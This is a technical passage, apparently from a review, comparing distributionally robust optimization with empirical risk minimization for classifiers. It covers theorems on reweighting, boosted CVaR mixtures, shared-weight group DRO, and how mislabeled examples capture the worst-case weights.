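Robust training lowers the worst-case logistic loss from 0.72 to 0.68, as intended. It does this by reducing the loss of the example at x = −5 from 2.35 to 1.11, though that example is still misclassified. Doing so moves the boundary past the six examples at x = −1, whose scores become slightly positive. This barely changes their loss but makes all six predictions wrong.

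DRO returns the ERM classifier for the zero-one loss, and for surrogate losses under the conditions of Theorem 2, but with a restricted model it can return a different one. The change comes from optimizing the surrogate loss and need not reduce errors of any kind. The example also shows that Lemma 1 guarantees little here, since the logistic and exponential losses are both calibrated.

Hu and colleagues' experiments with linear models are consistent with this. Average test error was higher with DRO than with ERM on all eight datasets, by 0.1 to 5.6 percentage points. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it was 11.5% with DRO and 10.0% with ERM. The gap was larger when they merged the classes of a letter-recognition dataset into two broad ones, with errors of 28.0% for DRO and 17.5% for ERM. DRO still had the lowest worst-case surrogate loss, as expected.

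Theorem 3 also holds for regression, but regression usually uses the same loss for training and evaluation, so a lower worst-case loss is a real gain. Hu and colleagues warn that the steeper loss still makes regression very sensitive to outliers.

Theorem 2 is about the true distribution, and Theorem 3 is about a finite dataset. The paper also leaves open whether, for a fixed radius, the solution on a finite dataset approaches the solution on the true distribution as the dataset grows.

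### Networks that fit every training example

The steeper loss matters much less once a large network's training losses are all close to zero. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies the effect of the weights in that case.

Generalized reweighting is any method that gives each example a weight at each training step and updates the parameters to reduce the weighted loss. The weights may change from step to step, as in DRO and group DRO, or be fixed in advance, as in importance weighting, which usually sets them so that every group counts equally. ERM is the special case of equal weights.

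The main idea is easiest to see for a linear model with the squared loss. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each input to the parameters, and the example weights affect only the size of the multiples. The parameters can therefore move only along combinations of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable point fits every label, so any reweighting method that drives the training loss to zero must end there.

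For example, suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and there are two training examples with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and labels 1 and −1. The third parameter never moves, so the only end point is (1, −1, 0). The weights on the examples affect how fast training gets there. With a learning rate of 1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the remaining error on the second example is 0.59 after five steps, compared with 0.03 for equal weights. After 100 steps it is below 0.0001 in both cases.

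This result assumes nothing about the weights except that the training loss reaches zero. It covers CVaR, even though CVaR gives many examples no weight at any given step. The CVaR is at least the average loss, so if the CVaR goes to zero, the average loss does too.

For the other results, Zhai and colleagues also assume that each weight converges to a positive limit. The training loss of the linear model then reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough. They extend the result to fully connected networks with the squared loss. If the reweighted network and the ERM network start from the same parameters, the difference between their predictions at any test input shrinks to zero as the layers become infinitely wide. The proof treats a very wide network as approximately linear in its parameters throughout training.

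It is less clear that DRO meets the assumption about the weights. For a divergence ball of fixed radius, the weights depend only on the relative sizes of the losses, so halving every loss leaves them unchanged. They need not become equal as the losses vanish, and the definition doesn't guarantee that they converge. Chi-square and CVaR DRO can also give some examples zero weight. Zhai and colleagues checked the assumption empirically only for group DRO.

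### Why weights fade under the logistic loss

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the parameters of a classifier that fits all its training data keep growing without limit. Its predictions depend on the direction in which they grow. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues show that, under the same assumption about the example weights, this direction is that of the max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin on the training data as large as possible for parameters of a given length. That classifier does not depend on the example weights.

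At large margins, the logistic loss is close to e^(−margin), so multiplying it by a weight of 100 gives about the same value as lowering the margin by ln 100, or about 4.6. This makes a large difference when margins are around 5 and almost none when they are in the thousands.

The same reasoning applies to DRO without any assumption about the weights. The weights average 1 over N examples, so none can exceed N, and the worst-case loss lies between the average loss and N times the average loss. With a million examples, a factor of N corresponds to 13.8 units of margin, which becomes negligible as the parameters grow. The best direction for any such worst-case loss therefore also approaches the max-margin direction. This result applies to the best model at each parameter norm, and not directly to the path that gradient descent takes.

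Zhai and colleagues could not extend the logistic result to wide networks, because the linear approximation fails when the parameters grow without limit. They therefore studied regularized networks, whose parameters stay finite.

### What regularization changes

The penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the parameters and their starting values. With it, the final model does depend on the weights, but this alone doesn't establish how much.

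For very wide networks trained with the squared loss, Zhai and colleagues show that if the regularized network's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of the unregularized ERM network by at most a constant times √ε. Robust training can therefore produce a clearly different model only if the penalty is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data.

For the logistic loss, the result is much weaker. The regularized network agrees with a max-margin classifier at test inputs where that classifier's score exceeds a constant times 1/√(−ln 2ε). Reducing the training loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰ lowers this threshold by only a little more than half. So under the theorem, robust and ordinary training can still disagree on a sizable share of the less clear-cut inputs, even when the training loss is tiny.

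Their experiments are small demonstrations. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using ERM, importance weighting and group DRO. With the squared loss, all three methods converged to the same parameters, even with a weak penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three models differed.

Training with the logistic loss ran for 10 million passes over the six images, then stopped because the loss had become too small for the computer to represent. The directions of the reweighted models still differed from that of ERM by about 0.06. Even this tiny problem did not reach the theorem's limit, and a practical training run stops far earlier.

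None of these experiments measured accuracy on new data, and none used DRO with an f-divergence. The claim in the paper's title that reweighting does not improve over ERM rests on the theorems and on larger empirical studies by others. Some of those studies found no significant improvement even when training stopped early. The theorems cannot explain this result because they apply only when training continues indefinitely.

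Zhai and colleagues also discuss changing the loss to one proposed by Wang and colleagues, which falls like a power of 1/margin instead of exponentially. With the loss 1/margin, a weight of 100 has the same effect on the loss as dividing the margin by 100, so the weights still matter however large the margins become. In the six-image experiment, a loss of this type produced directions that differed from ERM's by more than 0.22, and the gap was still growing at the end. Another option is to divide the scores of different classes by different constants, which directly gives small classes larger margins.

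### Later work: early training and smaller models

Newer research has mostly accepted the result about the end of training and looked for conditions under which it fails. Zhai's doctoral thesis, *Contextures* (2025), names strong regularization, early stopping and changes to the training set. Changing the training set works because the end point of training depends on which examples are in the set. The result therefore requires the weights to stay positive, since a weight of zero amounts to deleting an example.

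The thesis also claims that the result holds for other training methods, including momentum and Adam, as long as the training loss reaches zero. The argument about directions supports this for momentum, which only adds up past gradients. It does not cover Adam without further work, because Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so its steps are generally not combinations of the training inputs.

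*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines how reweighting speeds up the learning of rare classes. The experiment trained a small image network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with ten. With equal weights, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40 and separate common from rare classes by step 150, but it began to tell the two rare classes apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it improved on all classes at a similar pace and had balanced results by step 70. These figures are for the training images, so they measure learning speed, not accuracy on new data.

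They explain this with a simplified model that drops the network and treats the internal representation of each example as a free variable. With the squared loss, the model takes √R times as long to learn the difference between two rare classes as between two common ones, where R is the ratio of class sizes. For R = 10, that is about 3.2 times as long. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the two times equal without changing the end point.

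Those weights are fixed by class, whereas DRO computes its weights from the losses. Early in training, examples from rare classes that the network has not yet learned have high losses, so DRO would give them extra weight too. It would do the same for any mislabeled examples that the network has not yet memorized.

Another option is to train a smaller model. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies last-layer retraining, which refits only the final linear layer of a trained network and keeps its internal features fixed. With more examples than parameters, this layer generally cannot fit every example, so the example weights still affect the final model. The choice of weights then matters as it does for any restricted model. In the thirteen-example case, slightly tilting the weights toward one hard example moved the boundary across six easy ones.

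## Randomized classifiers and group-level weights as ways around the result

The zero-one theorem assumes that every loss is exactly 0 or 1 and that the adversary can weight each example separately. Randomized classifiers violate the first assumption, and group-level weights violate the second.

### Drawing a model for each prediction

In their work on boosted CVaR classification, Zhai and colleagues train several base models and give each one a probability. For every prediction, the system draws one model according to these probabilities and returns its answer. If models with a total probability of 0.2 misclassify an example, the expected loss on that example is 0.2.

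Their illustration has five models, each 90% accurate, with no two wrong on the same example, so their mistakes together cover half of the data. If one of the five is drawn uniformly at random for each prediction, the examples in that half have an expected loss of 0.2 and the rest have 0. The average is 0.1, the same as for any one of the models. At α = 0.1, a single model has a CVaR of 1, but the random draw has a CVaR of 0.2, since no example has a higher expected loss. The chi-square worst case at δ = 0.5 also falls, from 31% to 17%.

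These figures assume that the adversary fixes its weights before the draw. An adversary that saw which model was drawn could put all the weight on that model's mistakes, and the CVaR would again be 1. Zhai and colleagues define the CVaR of a randomized model in words as the expectation of the ordinary CVaR, which would be 1 in this example, but their formulas average each example's loss over the draw first, which gives 0.2. The lower figure applies if the system draws a new model for each person. If an operator draws one model and uses it for everyone, that model is still wrong for a tenth of them.

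Proposition 2 of the paper generalizes the example. If a randomized and a deterministic classifier have the same average error p, the randomized one's CVaR is no higher at every α. Both CVaRs are at most min(1, p/α), and the deterministic classifier's CVaR always equals this bound. A randomized classifier's CVaR equals p/α only if all its expected loss falls on a share α of the data or less.

The proposition covers only CVaR, but a similar result holds for chi-square when δ is small enough to keep every weight above zero. The worst-case loss is then the average loss plus √(δ × variance). Among losses between 0 and 1 with a given average, the variance is largest when every loss is 0 or 1, so a deterministic classifier has the highest worst-case error possible for its average error.

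### The majority vote and the coin toss

The five models could also vote. At least four of them are right on every example, so the majority is always right, and the vote has an average error and a CVaR of zero. The vote is deterministic and beats the random draw on both measures.

This does not contradict the theorem, which compares deterministic classifiers within a fixed set. A vote among five networks is usually not in the set of single networks, and neither is a random draw from them. Enlarging the set to include combinations of networks adds the vote, and minimizing the average error over this larger set finds a perfect classifier. In this example, the improvement over a single model comes from having five models, and drawing one at random loses most of that improvement.

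Randomizing can still help in other cases, but it can at best halve the worst-case error of a majority vote that weights each model by its probability of being drawn. The vote can be wrong on an example only if models with at least half of the total probability are wrong, so its loss on any example is at most twice the expected loss of the random draw. The same bound holds for the average loss under any weighting of the examples, including the worst case.

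A randomized classifier can also have a low worst-case error because it ignores the input. With two classes, a fair coin has an expected loss of 0.5 on every example, so its worst-case error is 50% at any radius. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore 0.5, while a deterministic classifier with 12% error has a CVaR of 1. Proposition 2 avoids this problem by comparing classifiers with the same average error, but a method that minimizes CVaR over randomized classifiers does not hold the average error fixed. The coin corresponds to the logistic model that outputs a score of zero for every input, which is the robust solution when the adversary can balance the labels.

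### Finding the mixture with LPBoost

Boosting trains a series of models, each on data reweighted toward the mistakes of earlier ones, and combines them. LPBoost is a version that finds its weights by linear programming, which optimizes a linear function under linear constraints. Zhai and colleagues adapt it by capping each example's weight at 1/α, as CVaR does.

Two linear programs use a record of which examples each existing base model gets wrong. The first chooses example weights to maximize the lowest weighted error among the base models. The second chooses the probabilities of drawing each model at random to minimize the CVaR of the resulting randomized classifier. Proposition 3 states that both programs have the same optimal value.

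In the five-model example, the adversary can give weight 2 to the half of the data on which some model errs and weight 0 to the rest. Every model then has a weighted error of 0.2, so no mixture of them can have a CVaR below 0.2. The equal mixture achieves exactly this value. To improve further, the system needs a new model that does better under these weights, which leads to the following training loop:

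1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Train a base model on the weighted data and record its mistakes.
3. Solve the linear program for the example weights, using all the models so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough models.
5. Solve the linear program for the model probabilities, using validation data.

The analysis assumes that the learner in step 2 can achieve a weighted error of at most g for any example weights. Zhai and colleagues call it an "unfair learner" because it only has to do well on average. Given enough models, the CVaR on the training data can come as close to g as desired. Plain LPBoost may need a number of models proportional to 1/α. Adding an entropy term, which keeps the example weights spread out, makes the number grow only with ln(1/α). The constants are large, though, and for α = 0.1 and a CVaR within 0.1 of g, the bound is about 7,400 models.

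Changing α would also require a new set of models, so the researchers designed α-AdaLPBoost, which needs less computation. It sets each example's weight in proportion to e^(ηm), where m is the number of earlier models that misclassified the example. They used η = 1, so each mistake multiplies the weight by about 2.7. α affects only step 5, so a user can change it without retraining. With 50,000 training examples and equal probability on all the models, the expected loss on every example can come within 0.1 of g after about 540 models.

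These guarantees apply to the training data. If the first network already fits every training example, its training CVaR is zero and cannot be improved. The theorems do not explain why the method might still help on new data.

### Experiments with boosted CVaR

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | predict whether a defendant will reoffend | three-layer network | 100 |
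| CelebA | tell blond hair from other hair | ResNet-18 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | sort small photographs into 10 classes | small Wide ResNet | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | sort small photographs into 100 classes | larger Wide ResNet | 50 |

They fine-tuned every base model on the weighted data, starting from a network already trained for a few epochs with ERM. One baseline was a single ERM network. The other, "AdaBoost + Average", used the same base models as α-AdaLPBoost but gave them equal probabilities. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and plotted the CVaR of the zero-one loss on test data against α, but gave no table of values.

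At small α, the CVaR of α-AdaLPBoost was close to that of AdaBoost + Average and much lower than that of ERM. At large α it matched ERM, because the linear program gave almost all the probability to the first model, which was trained with equal weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its average error was mostly between those of the two baselines, and ERM had the lowest. The improvement slowed after about 30 models, and training that many took three to six times as long as ERM.

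These results do not establish the researchers' conclusion that the mixture has better tail performance than any deterministic model. The researchers rely on the theorem that ERM has the lowest CVaR among deterministic models, but that theorem concerns the classifier with the lowest zero-one loss in a fixed set. Their baseline was one network trained with cross-entropy and scored on new data. The comparison also left out a majority vote of the same base models, which is also deterministic.

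Part of the gap arises because the ERM network's CVaR saturates at 1 wherever α is below its test error. A mixture has a lower CVaR unless every model in it misclassifies the same fraction α or more of the data. This lower CVaR is only weak evidence that the mixture's predictions are useful.

Zhai and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The mixture improves performance on the tail by lowering accuracy on the majority group. Users can also exploit the randomness by trying again, for example by reapplying for a credit card until they are approved. If one of five equally likely models wrongly approves an applicant, that applicant has a 20% chance of approval on each attempt and a 67% chance of at least one approval in five attempts.

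Randomization also leaves the adversary free to choose any examples, even unrelated ones. The researchers acknowledge that the model with the lowest CVaR need not have the lowest worst-group loss. They also note that group DRO follows from their boosting scheme if groups replace individual examples.

### One weight for a whole group

 The remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2018 limits the adversary directly. The user divides the training data into groups, and the adversary may change how common each group is but not the mix of examples inside it. Let group s make up a share pₛ of the data and have average loss Rₛ. The adversary then solves

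maximize over w the sum Σₛ pₛ wₛ Rₛ

where no wₛ is negative, Σₛ pₛ wₛ = 1, and Σₛ pₛ f(wₛ) ≤ δ. These are the usual conditions with one weight per group, so the name shared-weight DRO fits the method.

The groups can be the classes or finer categories within a class, such as influenza types A, B and C under the label "flu". They can also reflect when or where someone collected the data. With KL, a group's weight is proportional to exp(Rₛ/γ), and computing the weights adds almost no computation to training.

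Unlike group DRO, the method has a radius δ. With the chi-square divergence, if δ is at least 1/p − 1, where p is the smallest group's share, the adversary can put all the weight on any one group, and the two methods have the same objective. At smaller radii, the loss on the other groups still affects the objective.

### Why the ranking changes

The earlier dataset of 1,000 examples, with a group of 100, shows that the zero-one theorem's conclusion can fail when there is one weight for the group and one for everything else. Classifier A makes 100 evenly spread mistakes, B misclassifies exactly the group, and a third classifier makes 120 evenly spread mistakes. At chi-square radius 0.5, the worst-case errors are 10% for A, 31% for B and 12% for the third classifier. The third classifier makes more mistakes than B but has a much lower worst-case error.

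For chi-square and a modest radius, Hu and colleagues split this structured worst-case error into two parts:

structured worst-case error = R + √δ × √(Σₛ pₛ (Rₛ − R)²)

Here R is the average error and Rₛ is the error in group s. The second term is called the sensitivity. It comes from the adversary's best weights, which are 1 + √δ (Rₛ − R)/S, where S is the square root on the right. The formula holds as long as none of these weights is negative. In the example, S is 0 for A and 0.3 for B.

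The formula resembles the one for separate weights, average plus √(δ × variance), but it uses only the variance between group averages. The total variance of the losses is this variance plus the average variance within groups. For the zero-one loss, the error rate fixes the total, but how it splits into the two parts depends on where the mistakes fall. A and B both have a total variance of 0.09, which is all within groups for A and all between groups for B.

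Theorem 2, which says that robust training recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier, also fails when all examples in a group share a weight. Suppose the groups are the classes, and the adversary gives cat examples twice the weight of dog examples. An image that people label "dog" 60% of the time then counts as a cat with probability 57%, so the robust classifier predicts "cat". In the original proof, the adversary could respond by moving weight back to the dog label for this image alone, but with shared weights it would have to do so for every image at once.

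Hu and colleagues also prove that, for linear models under mild conditions, the solution on a finite dataset approaches the solution on the true distribution. The error shrinks like N^(−1/4), where N is the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

### Experiments with shared weights

Hu and colleagues compared ERM, plain DRO and shared-weight DRO on eight datasets. They trained linear models with cross-entropy loss and chose the regularization strength by five-fold cross-validation. They used the KL divergence with δ = 0.5 both for training and for computing the structured worst-case error on test data. The figures are percentages averaged over 50 random train/test splits.

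In one set of tests, the groups were the classes:

| Dataset | Average error: ERM | Plain DRO | Shared weights | Structured worst case: ERM | Plain DRO | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| fourclass | 24.0 | 25.7 | 27.2 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
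| 20news | 28.9 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

For the other set, they merged the classes of four datasets into broader ones and used the original classes as groups. MNIST became telling odd digits from even ones, and 20news, a collection of newsgroup posts, went from 20 classes to seven topics. Satimage and letter became two-class problems.

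| Dataset | Average error: ERM | Plain DRO | Shared weights | Structured worst case: ERM | Plain DRO | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20news | 19.0 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 31.1 |
| satimage | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| letter | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| MNIST | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

Shared-weight DRO had a lower structured worst-case error than plain DRO in all twelve comparisons, and than ERM in eleven. On satimage with the classes as groups, it tied with ERM and had an average error seven points higher. Plain DRO did worse than ERM on the structured measure in nine of the twelve, so giving the adversary more freedom did not protect against this narrower kind of shift.

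The increase in average error varies widely. On the merged satimage data, shared weights raised the average error by 4.3 points over ERM and lowered the structured worst-case error by 11.6 points. On the merged letter data, they nearly doubled the average error, from 17.5% to 34.2%, and lowered the worst-case error by 9.1 points. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the shift is. Hu and colleagues suggest estimating the average error and the sensitivity by cross-validation and adjusting δ to balance them.

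The satimage result is also no better than a coin toss. Shared-weight DRO had a structured worst-case error of 50.5%, while a fair coin has 50% on a two-class problem. In the paper's appendix, the average logistic test loss on the merged satimage data was 0.69 for plain DRO and 0.68 for shared-weight DRO, about the same as for a model that outputs zero everywhere. Both had shrunk their scores almost to zero. Plain DRO also had a loss of 0.68 on the merged MNIST data, but its error there was only 13.7%, so most of the tiny scores still had the right sign.

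The same tests with chi-square at δ = 0.5 gave smaller differences, as expected from a weaker adversary. On the merged satimage data, the structured worst-case errors were 53.9% for ERM, 56.7% for plain DRO and 47.0% for shared weights. On the merged letter data, shared weights did slightly worse than ERM, at 38.9% against 38.0%, and had a higher average error.

### Choosing the groups

All these tests used the same groups and radius in training as in the test shift, so they measure how the method performs when the user has guessed the shift correctly. The models were also all linear. In large networks that fit their training data, the effect of group weights would usually fade, as the effect of example weights does.

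A poor choice of groups can hide a failure. Suppose the 1,000-example dataset is divided into two halves, each with 50 members of the group that B always gets wrong. B's error rate is then 10% in both halves, so its sensitivity is zero and its structured worst-case error is 10%, the same as A's. Very fine groups cause the opposite problem. If every example is its own group, the adversary can reweight each example separately, as before, and the zero-one theorem applies again. Some of the group labels may also be wrong.

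Users can also build the alternative distributions from knowledge of how the data arose. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) restricts the adversary to mixtures of "worlds", each pairing one environment, such as a hospital, with one labeler, such as a radiologist. The paper tests its theory only on synthetic data.

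## How the worst case settles on mislabeled and outlying examples

Robust training in effect uses a steeper loss, so examples with high losses gain influence whatever the reason for their loss. Waterbirds on land have high losses as long as a model relies on the background. Landbirds mislabeled as waterbirds also have high losses. The adversary divides its weight between the two kinds of example and tends to give more to the mislabeled ones, because a model that has learned the task well has its highest losses on them.

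### The weights at fixed losses

Hold the model fixed, so that the adversary faces a list of N losses. With a Lagrange multiplier η for the condition that the weights average 1 and γ for the limit on the divergence, every positive weight satisfies

f′(rᵢ) = (ℓᵢ − η)/γ

Since f is convex, f′ never decreases, and a higher loss brings a higher weight. Putting in each version's own f gives the formulas:

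- For KL, f′(t) = ln t + 1, so rᵢ is exp(ℓᵢ/γ) divided by the average of exp(ℓ/γ) over all examples.
- For chi-square, f′(t) = 2(t − 1), so rᵢ = 1 + (ℓᵢ − η)/(2γ), or zero where this is negative. If no weight reaches zero, this equals 1 + √δ(ℓᵢ − L)/σ, where L is the average loss and σ the standard deviation of the losses.
- For CVaR, f is flat up to the cap, so rᵢ = 1/α for every loss above a cutoff and 0 for every loss below it.

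Under KL at temperature γ = 1, an example with loss 4 gets about 12 times the weight of one with loss 1.5.

Suppose a fraction ε of the data is contaminated. Under CVaR no weight exceeds 1/α, so the contaminated examples can receive at most ε/α of the total weight, or all of it if ε is at least α. They reach this share whenever they all fall within the fraction α with the highest losses. With 1% bad labels, their share can be a tenth at α = 0.1 and half at α = 0.02.

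For the other two versions, chi-square and KL, the formula for the worst-case zero-one loss gives the largest share of weight that any set of examples can receive. That share equals the worst-case error of a classifier that is wrong on exactly that set. At δ = 0.5, contaminated examples that make up 1% of the data can receive up to 8% of the weight under chi-square and 22% under KL. These limits hold however large the losses become, because the radius constrains the weights.

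### One hundred examples

In a hypothetical set of 100 training examples, 90 are easy, with loss 0.1. Five come from a rare group that the model has not learned yet, with loss 1.5, and five have wrong labels, with loss 4. The average loss is 0.365 and the standard deviation is 0.89. The table shows each kind's share of the total weight.

| Version | 90 easy | 5 rare | 5 mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
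| ERM | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| KL, temperature 1 (δ about 1.5) | 25.2% | 5.7% | 69.1% |
| KL, δ = 0.5 (temperature about 1.6) | 55.6% | 7.5% | 36.9% |
| Chi-square, δ = 0.5 | 71.0% | 9.5% | 19.5% |
| Chi-square, δ = 9 | 9.4% | 24.2% | 66.4% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

KL at temperature 1 multiplies a mislabeled example's weight by almost 14 but a rare-group example's weight by only 1.1, even when it is chosen to protect the rare group.

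The last row shows a problem with the textbook choice of α for protecting the rare group, which is α = 0.05 because the group makes up 5% of the data. At that setting the adversary can put all its weight on any five examples, and it picks the five with wrong labels. Without those five, the same CVaR would put all its weight on the rare group. Chi-square and KL behave the same way at radii of 19 and about 3.0, respectively, which cover every group of this size. CVaR at α = 0.1 does better only because the rare group and the bad labels together happen to fill the worst tenth.

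The weights understate the effect on training, because a model's response to an example also depends on the slope of its loss. For the logistic loss, the size of the slope is 1 − e^(−ℓ), which is 0.10 for the easy examples, 0.78 for the rare ones and 0.98 for the mislabeled ones. Multiplying weight by slope gives each example's pull on the model's scores. Under ERM, the mislabeled examples supply 28% of the total pull and the rare group 22%. Chi-square at δ = 0.5 raises the mislabeled share to 57% and leaves the rare group at 22%. KL at temperature 1 raises the mislabeled share to 91% and lowers the rare group's to 6%. Of the versions in the table, only CVaR at α = 0.1 raises the rare group's share, to 44%.

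Some KL methods fix the temperature instead of the radius, which removes the cap on the mislabeled examples' share of the weight. If their losses rise from 4 to 8, their share at temperature 1 rises from 69% to 99%. With the radius fixed at 1.5, their share can never exceed 70%.

### Feedback during training

These weights are only the starting point, since the model responds to them and the losses change.

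A flexible model can memorize a mislabeled example, lowering its loss without disturbing the others much. Suppose for simplicity that the model can move each example's score separately. Under KL at temperature 1, the scores of the five mislabeled examples initially move toward the wrong labels 14 times as fast as under ERM, while those of the easy examples improve at about a quarter of their ERM speed. The rare group gets as much weight as the mislabeled examples only when the mislabeled losses have dropped to 1.5. By then the mislabeled margins have gone from −4.0 to −1.2, so the model is most of the way to learning the wrong labels. ERM would also memorize these examples if training went on long enough, but it gives the easy examples more weight early in training. Stopping early therefore offers some protection under ERM, but less under DRO.

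A limited model cannot fit the mislabeled examples without fitting others worse. The losses on the mislabeled examples stay high, so their weights stay high, and the decision boundary moves toward them until the losses on the good examples rise enough to stop it. In the earlier case of thirteen examples, one hard point made the model misclassify six easy ones this way.

When wrong labels are spread evenly over all inputs, moving the decision boundary doesn't help, so the scores shrink instead. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at every input and α is 2ε or less, CVaR can give the wrong labels as much total weight as the correct ones, which drives every score to zero. With 5% wrong labels, this happens at α = 0.1, which is not an extreme setting.

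### The COMPAS experiments

In their paper on *DORO*, a method that discards the highest losses before taking the worst case, Zhai and colleagues tested whether outliers explain DRO's poor results. They trained a two-layer network with ERM, CVaR and chi-square DRO on 5,049 examples from the COMPAS data on reoffending. Race and sex define four overlapping groups in the data (White, Others, Male, Female). The researchers plotted test accuracy during training, both on average and for the worst group.

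On the original data, both DRO methods stayed below ERM on both measures, and their accuracy fluctuated. The researchers then removed suspected outliers from the training set in five rounds. In each round, they trained a new network with ERM and deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, leaving 4,049 examples at the end. On this reduced set, both DRO methods trained stably and performed well.

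Finally, they flipped 20% of the labels in the reduced set at random, about 810 labels. ERM got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

The paper shows these results as curves, but a later comparison suggests the size of the gap on the original data. For that comparison, the researchers tuned α and chose the best epoch by worst-group accuracy on held-out data with group labels. Worst-group test accuracy was 68.8% for ERM, 68.2% for CVaR and 67.3% for chi-square. The methods therefore seem to differ less than the swings during training suggest, at least when group labels are available for choosing the epoch.

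### Outliers or hard cases?

The label-flipping experiment gives better evidence than the removal experiment, because the researchers knew that the flipped labels were wrong and changed nothing else. It shows that label noise is enough to spoil DRO on this task. The removal experiment tests whether outliers already in COMPAS caused the problems on the original data, but its results are harder to interpret.

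A network trained by ERM is wrong on about 31% of COMPAS test cases. The 1,000 deleted examples, a fifth of the training data, were therefore mostly people whose outcome went against the network's prediction. A few of these outcomes may be recording errors, but defendants' records only partly determine who reoffends, and a defendant with a long record who doesn't reoffend is an ordinary case. Deleting such people makes the task easier, because the remaining labels mostly agree with ERM's predictions. The losses are then low and even, so the adversary gains little from any choice of weights. DRO would look better after this procedure even if the original data contained no outliers. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may delete good examples and miss bad ones.

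They also point out that the training and test losses of DRO fell steadily while accuracy swung, and conclude that the instability comes from outliers rather than a failure of optimization. The steady losses do make it unlikely that training was diverging, but labels this uncertain can produce the same pattern without any outliers. If the less likely label has a 30% chance at every input, CVaR can balance the labels at any α up to 0.6, and chi-square at any δ above about 0.19. The scores then shrink toward zero. Moving a score from 0.05 to −0.05 reverses the prediction but changes the logistic loss by only 0.05, so accuracy can jump around while the worst-case loss hardly moves. Similarly, in the flipped data, where 20% of labels are wrong, CVaR can balance the labels at any α up to 0.4. Plots of the scores would help distinguish the two explanations.

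A third possible cause is the small number of examples behind each update. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train with a version of CVaR that uses only the highest-loss part of each batch. They always use at least half of the batch, because a fraction of 0.3 would leave only 38 of 128 examples and make the updates large and unstable. Bad labels make this instability worse, but it can occur without them.

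Zhai and colleagues cite as further support the higher test errors that Hu and colleagues found for plain DRO. Those experiments neither removed nor added outliers, so they are consistent with the explanation but do not test it.

### Later measurements with noisy labels

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, ran larger tests on the benchmark photographs of birds and celebrities. They flipped each training label with a fixed probability and measured the worst-group accuracy of group DRO and AFR. AFR refits a network's last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples and, unlike group DRO, needs group labels only for validation.

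| Labels flipped | Birds: group DRO | Birds: AFR | Celebrities: group DRO | Celebrities: AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 58.7% | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 59.5% | 67.7% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 54.8% | 58.8% |

Both tasks have two classes, so random guessing would give about 50% accuracy in every group. At 30% label noise, group DRO does barely better. With clean labels, ERM reached 62.6% on the bird task and 47.7% on the celebrity task.

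The adversary in group DRO must give all members of a group the same weight, so it cannot single out the wrong labels. One likely reason that group DRO's performance still falls is that its groups depend on the class labels. Only 56 of the 4,795 bird photographs show a waterbird on land, while well over half show a landbird on land. If the groups are assigned from the noisy labels, flipping the labels of a tenth of the landbirds on land adds at least 240 of them to the group "waterbird on land". That group would then consist mostly of landbirds, and group DRO would give it a high weight.

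The noise table has no results for ERM, so it doesn't show how much of the fall is due to the worst-case weights and how much any training method would suffer. The task can still be learned at 30% noise, since Jo and colleagues' own method reached 85.3% on the birds and 78.2% on the celebrities. That method sets the weights without using losses, but it relies on a small validation set with clean labels and known groups.

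Wang and colleagues report a more favorable result. Their method, CreDRO, trains several networks on CIFAR-10, each using a different share of the batch, from the highest-loss half up to every example. Disagreement among the networks measures uncertainty, which should be higher for images unlike the training data. The researchers flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels and compared CreDRO with a control that gives extra weight to random examples.

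With 20% of the labels wrong, CreDRO's uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers with a score of 88.9, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The control scored 83.8, so focusing on high losses still helped, although CreDRO had scored 96.6 with the original labels.

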